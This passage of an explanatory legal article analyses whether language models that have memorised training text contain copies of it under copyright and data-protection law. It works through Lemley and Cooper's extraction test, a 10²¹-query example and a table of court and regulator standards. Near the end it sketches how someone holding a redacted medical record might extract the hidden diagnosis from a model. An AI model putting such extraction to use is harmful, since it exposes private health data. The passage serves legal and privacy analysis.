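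Cooper and Grimmelmann also hold that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. The format doesn't matter, since a film stored on a disk as ones and zeros is still a copy of the film. Whether anyone prompts the model doesn't matter either, because extraction only reveals what the weights already contain. The model doesn't have to produce the text every time, as long as its probability of producing a near-exact copy is high enough to rule out coincidence.

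A. Feder Cooper also co-wrote the article with Mark Lemley. They accept the same account of memorization but predict that US courts will ask whether the work is straightforward to extract. Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, because a short prompt and a deterministic decoding method produce nearly all of it. As far as current methods can show, the model doesn't contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*, because thousands of attempts have failed to produce any significant part of the book.

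Works that appear only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts are harder to classify. Lemley and Cooper argue that the model doesn't hold the 999 unsuccessful outputs ready-made, so it seems wrong to say that it holds the successful one. They compare this to Microsoft Word, which can produce any novel but doesn't contain them all, because the user has to type the words. They acknowledge the counterargument that the memorized output might have a probability of one in a thousand while each of the others has one in a hundred million. This seriously weakens the comparison, because Word doesn't make one novel any likelier than another.

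Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that such a work is probably not a copy in the legal sense. They compare what the model stores to a set of ingredients rather than a finished dish.

They consider the likely outcome unsatisfying as policy. A developer could be liable for text that no user ever sees. Companies that publish their weights would face greater liability because every download makes another copy, although publishing a model doesn't make it memorize more. A model's legal status could also change when researchers find a better attack, even though its weights stay the same.

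Lemley and Cooper would prefer a law based only on what a model outputs, but they doubt that current US law allows this. Courts could still avoid some of the consequences by treating a copy that is very hard to extract as too trivial to infringe, which would extend existing doctrine, or by excusing it as fair use. Lemley discloses that he used to represent AI developers in some of the cases the article discusses.

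### A passage that takes 10²¹ queries

Suppose someone would need to draw 10²¹ random samples from a model to have a 95 percent chance of getting a particular 50-token passage from a novel in its training data. Each sample then has about a 3 × 10⁻²¹ chance of producing the passage, and drawing them all at a thousand per second would take about 32 billion years.

Suppose also that no passage in a comparable later novel has a probability above 10⁻²⁷, which was the threshold for *The Hunger Games* in Llama 3.1 70B. The passage is then at least three million times as likely as any passage in the unseen novel, so the model has clearly memorized it.

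| Standard | Likely result for this passage |
|---|---|
| Cooper and Grimmelmann | A copy, if ruling out coincidence is enough |
| US Copyright Office | A copy, if the weights count as containing the passage |
| Munich court | A copy, if any possibility of reconstruction is enough, but there would be no output to show the court |
| English High Court | A copy only if the judge accepts the probabilities as proof of storage |
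| Lemley and Cooper's prediction | Not a copy, unless another method extracts it easily |
| European Data Protection Board | Sampling alone would be too slow to count, but regulators would have to consider other attacks |

Lemley and Cooper treat text as easy to retrieve if a deterministic method can produce it from a single prompt, even if random sampling rarely does. Greedy decoding is deterministic and can produce some unlikely passages on the first try, so the number of queries that random sampling needs doesn't determine whether a passage is easy to retrieve under their test. Two passages with the same probability could therefore differ in legal status if greedy decoding produces only one of them.

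Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition also requires that someone could reconstruct the text from the model. A person with the model and the prompt would need about 68 more bits of information to reconstruct this passage. An ordinary passage of this length takes about 135 bits, so they would have to supply about half. Someone typing a passage into Microsoft Word supplies all of the information, while someone extracting *Harry Potter* from Llama supplies almost none. Lemley and Cooper leave open how much information a file must hold to contain a work.

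For data protection, suppose the same 50 tokens come from a medical record and include a diagnosis. Nobody would make 10²¹ queries, but nearly all of the 68 bits might come from the ordinary words around the diagnosis. Someone with a redacted copy of the record already has those words and might get the diagnosis from the model on the first attempt.
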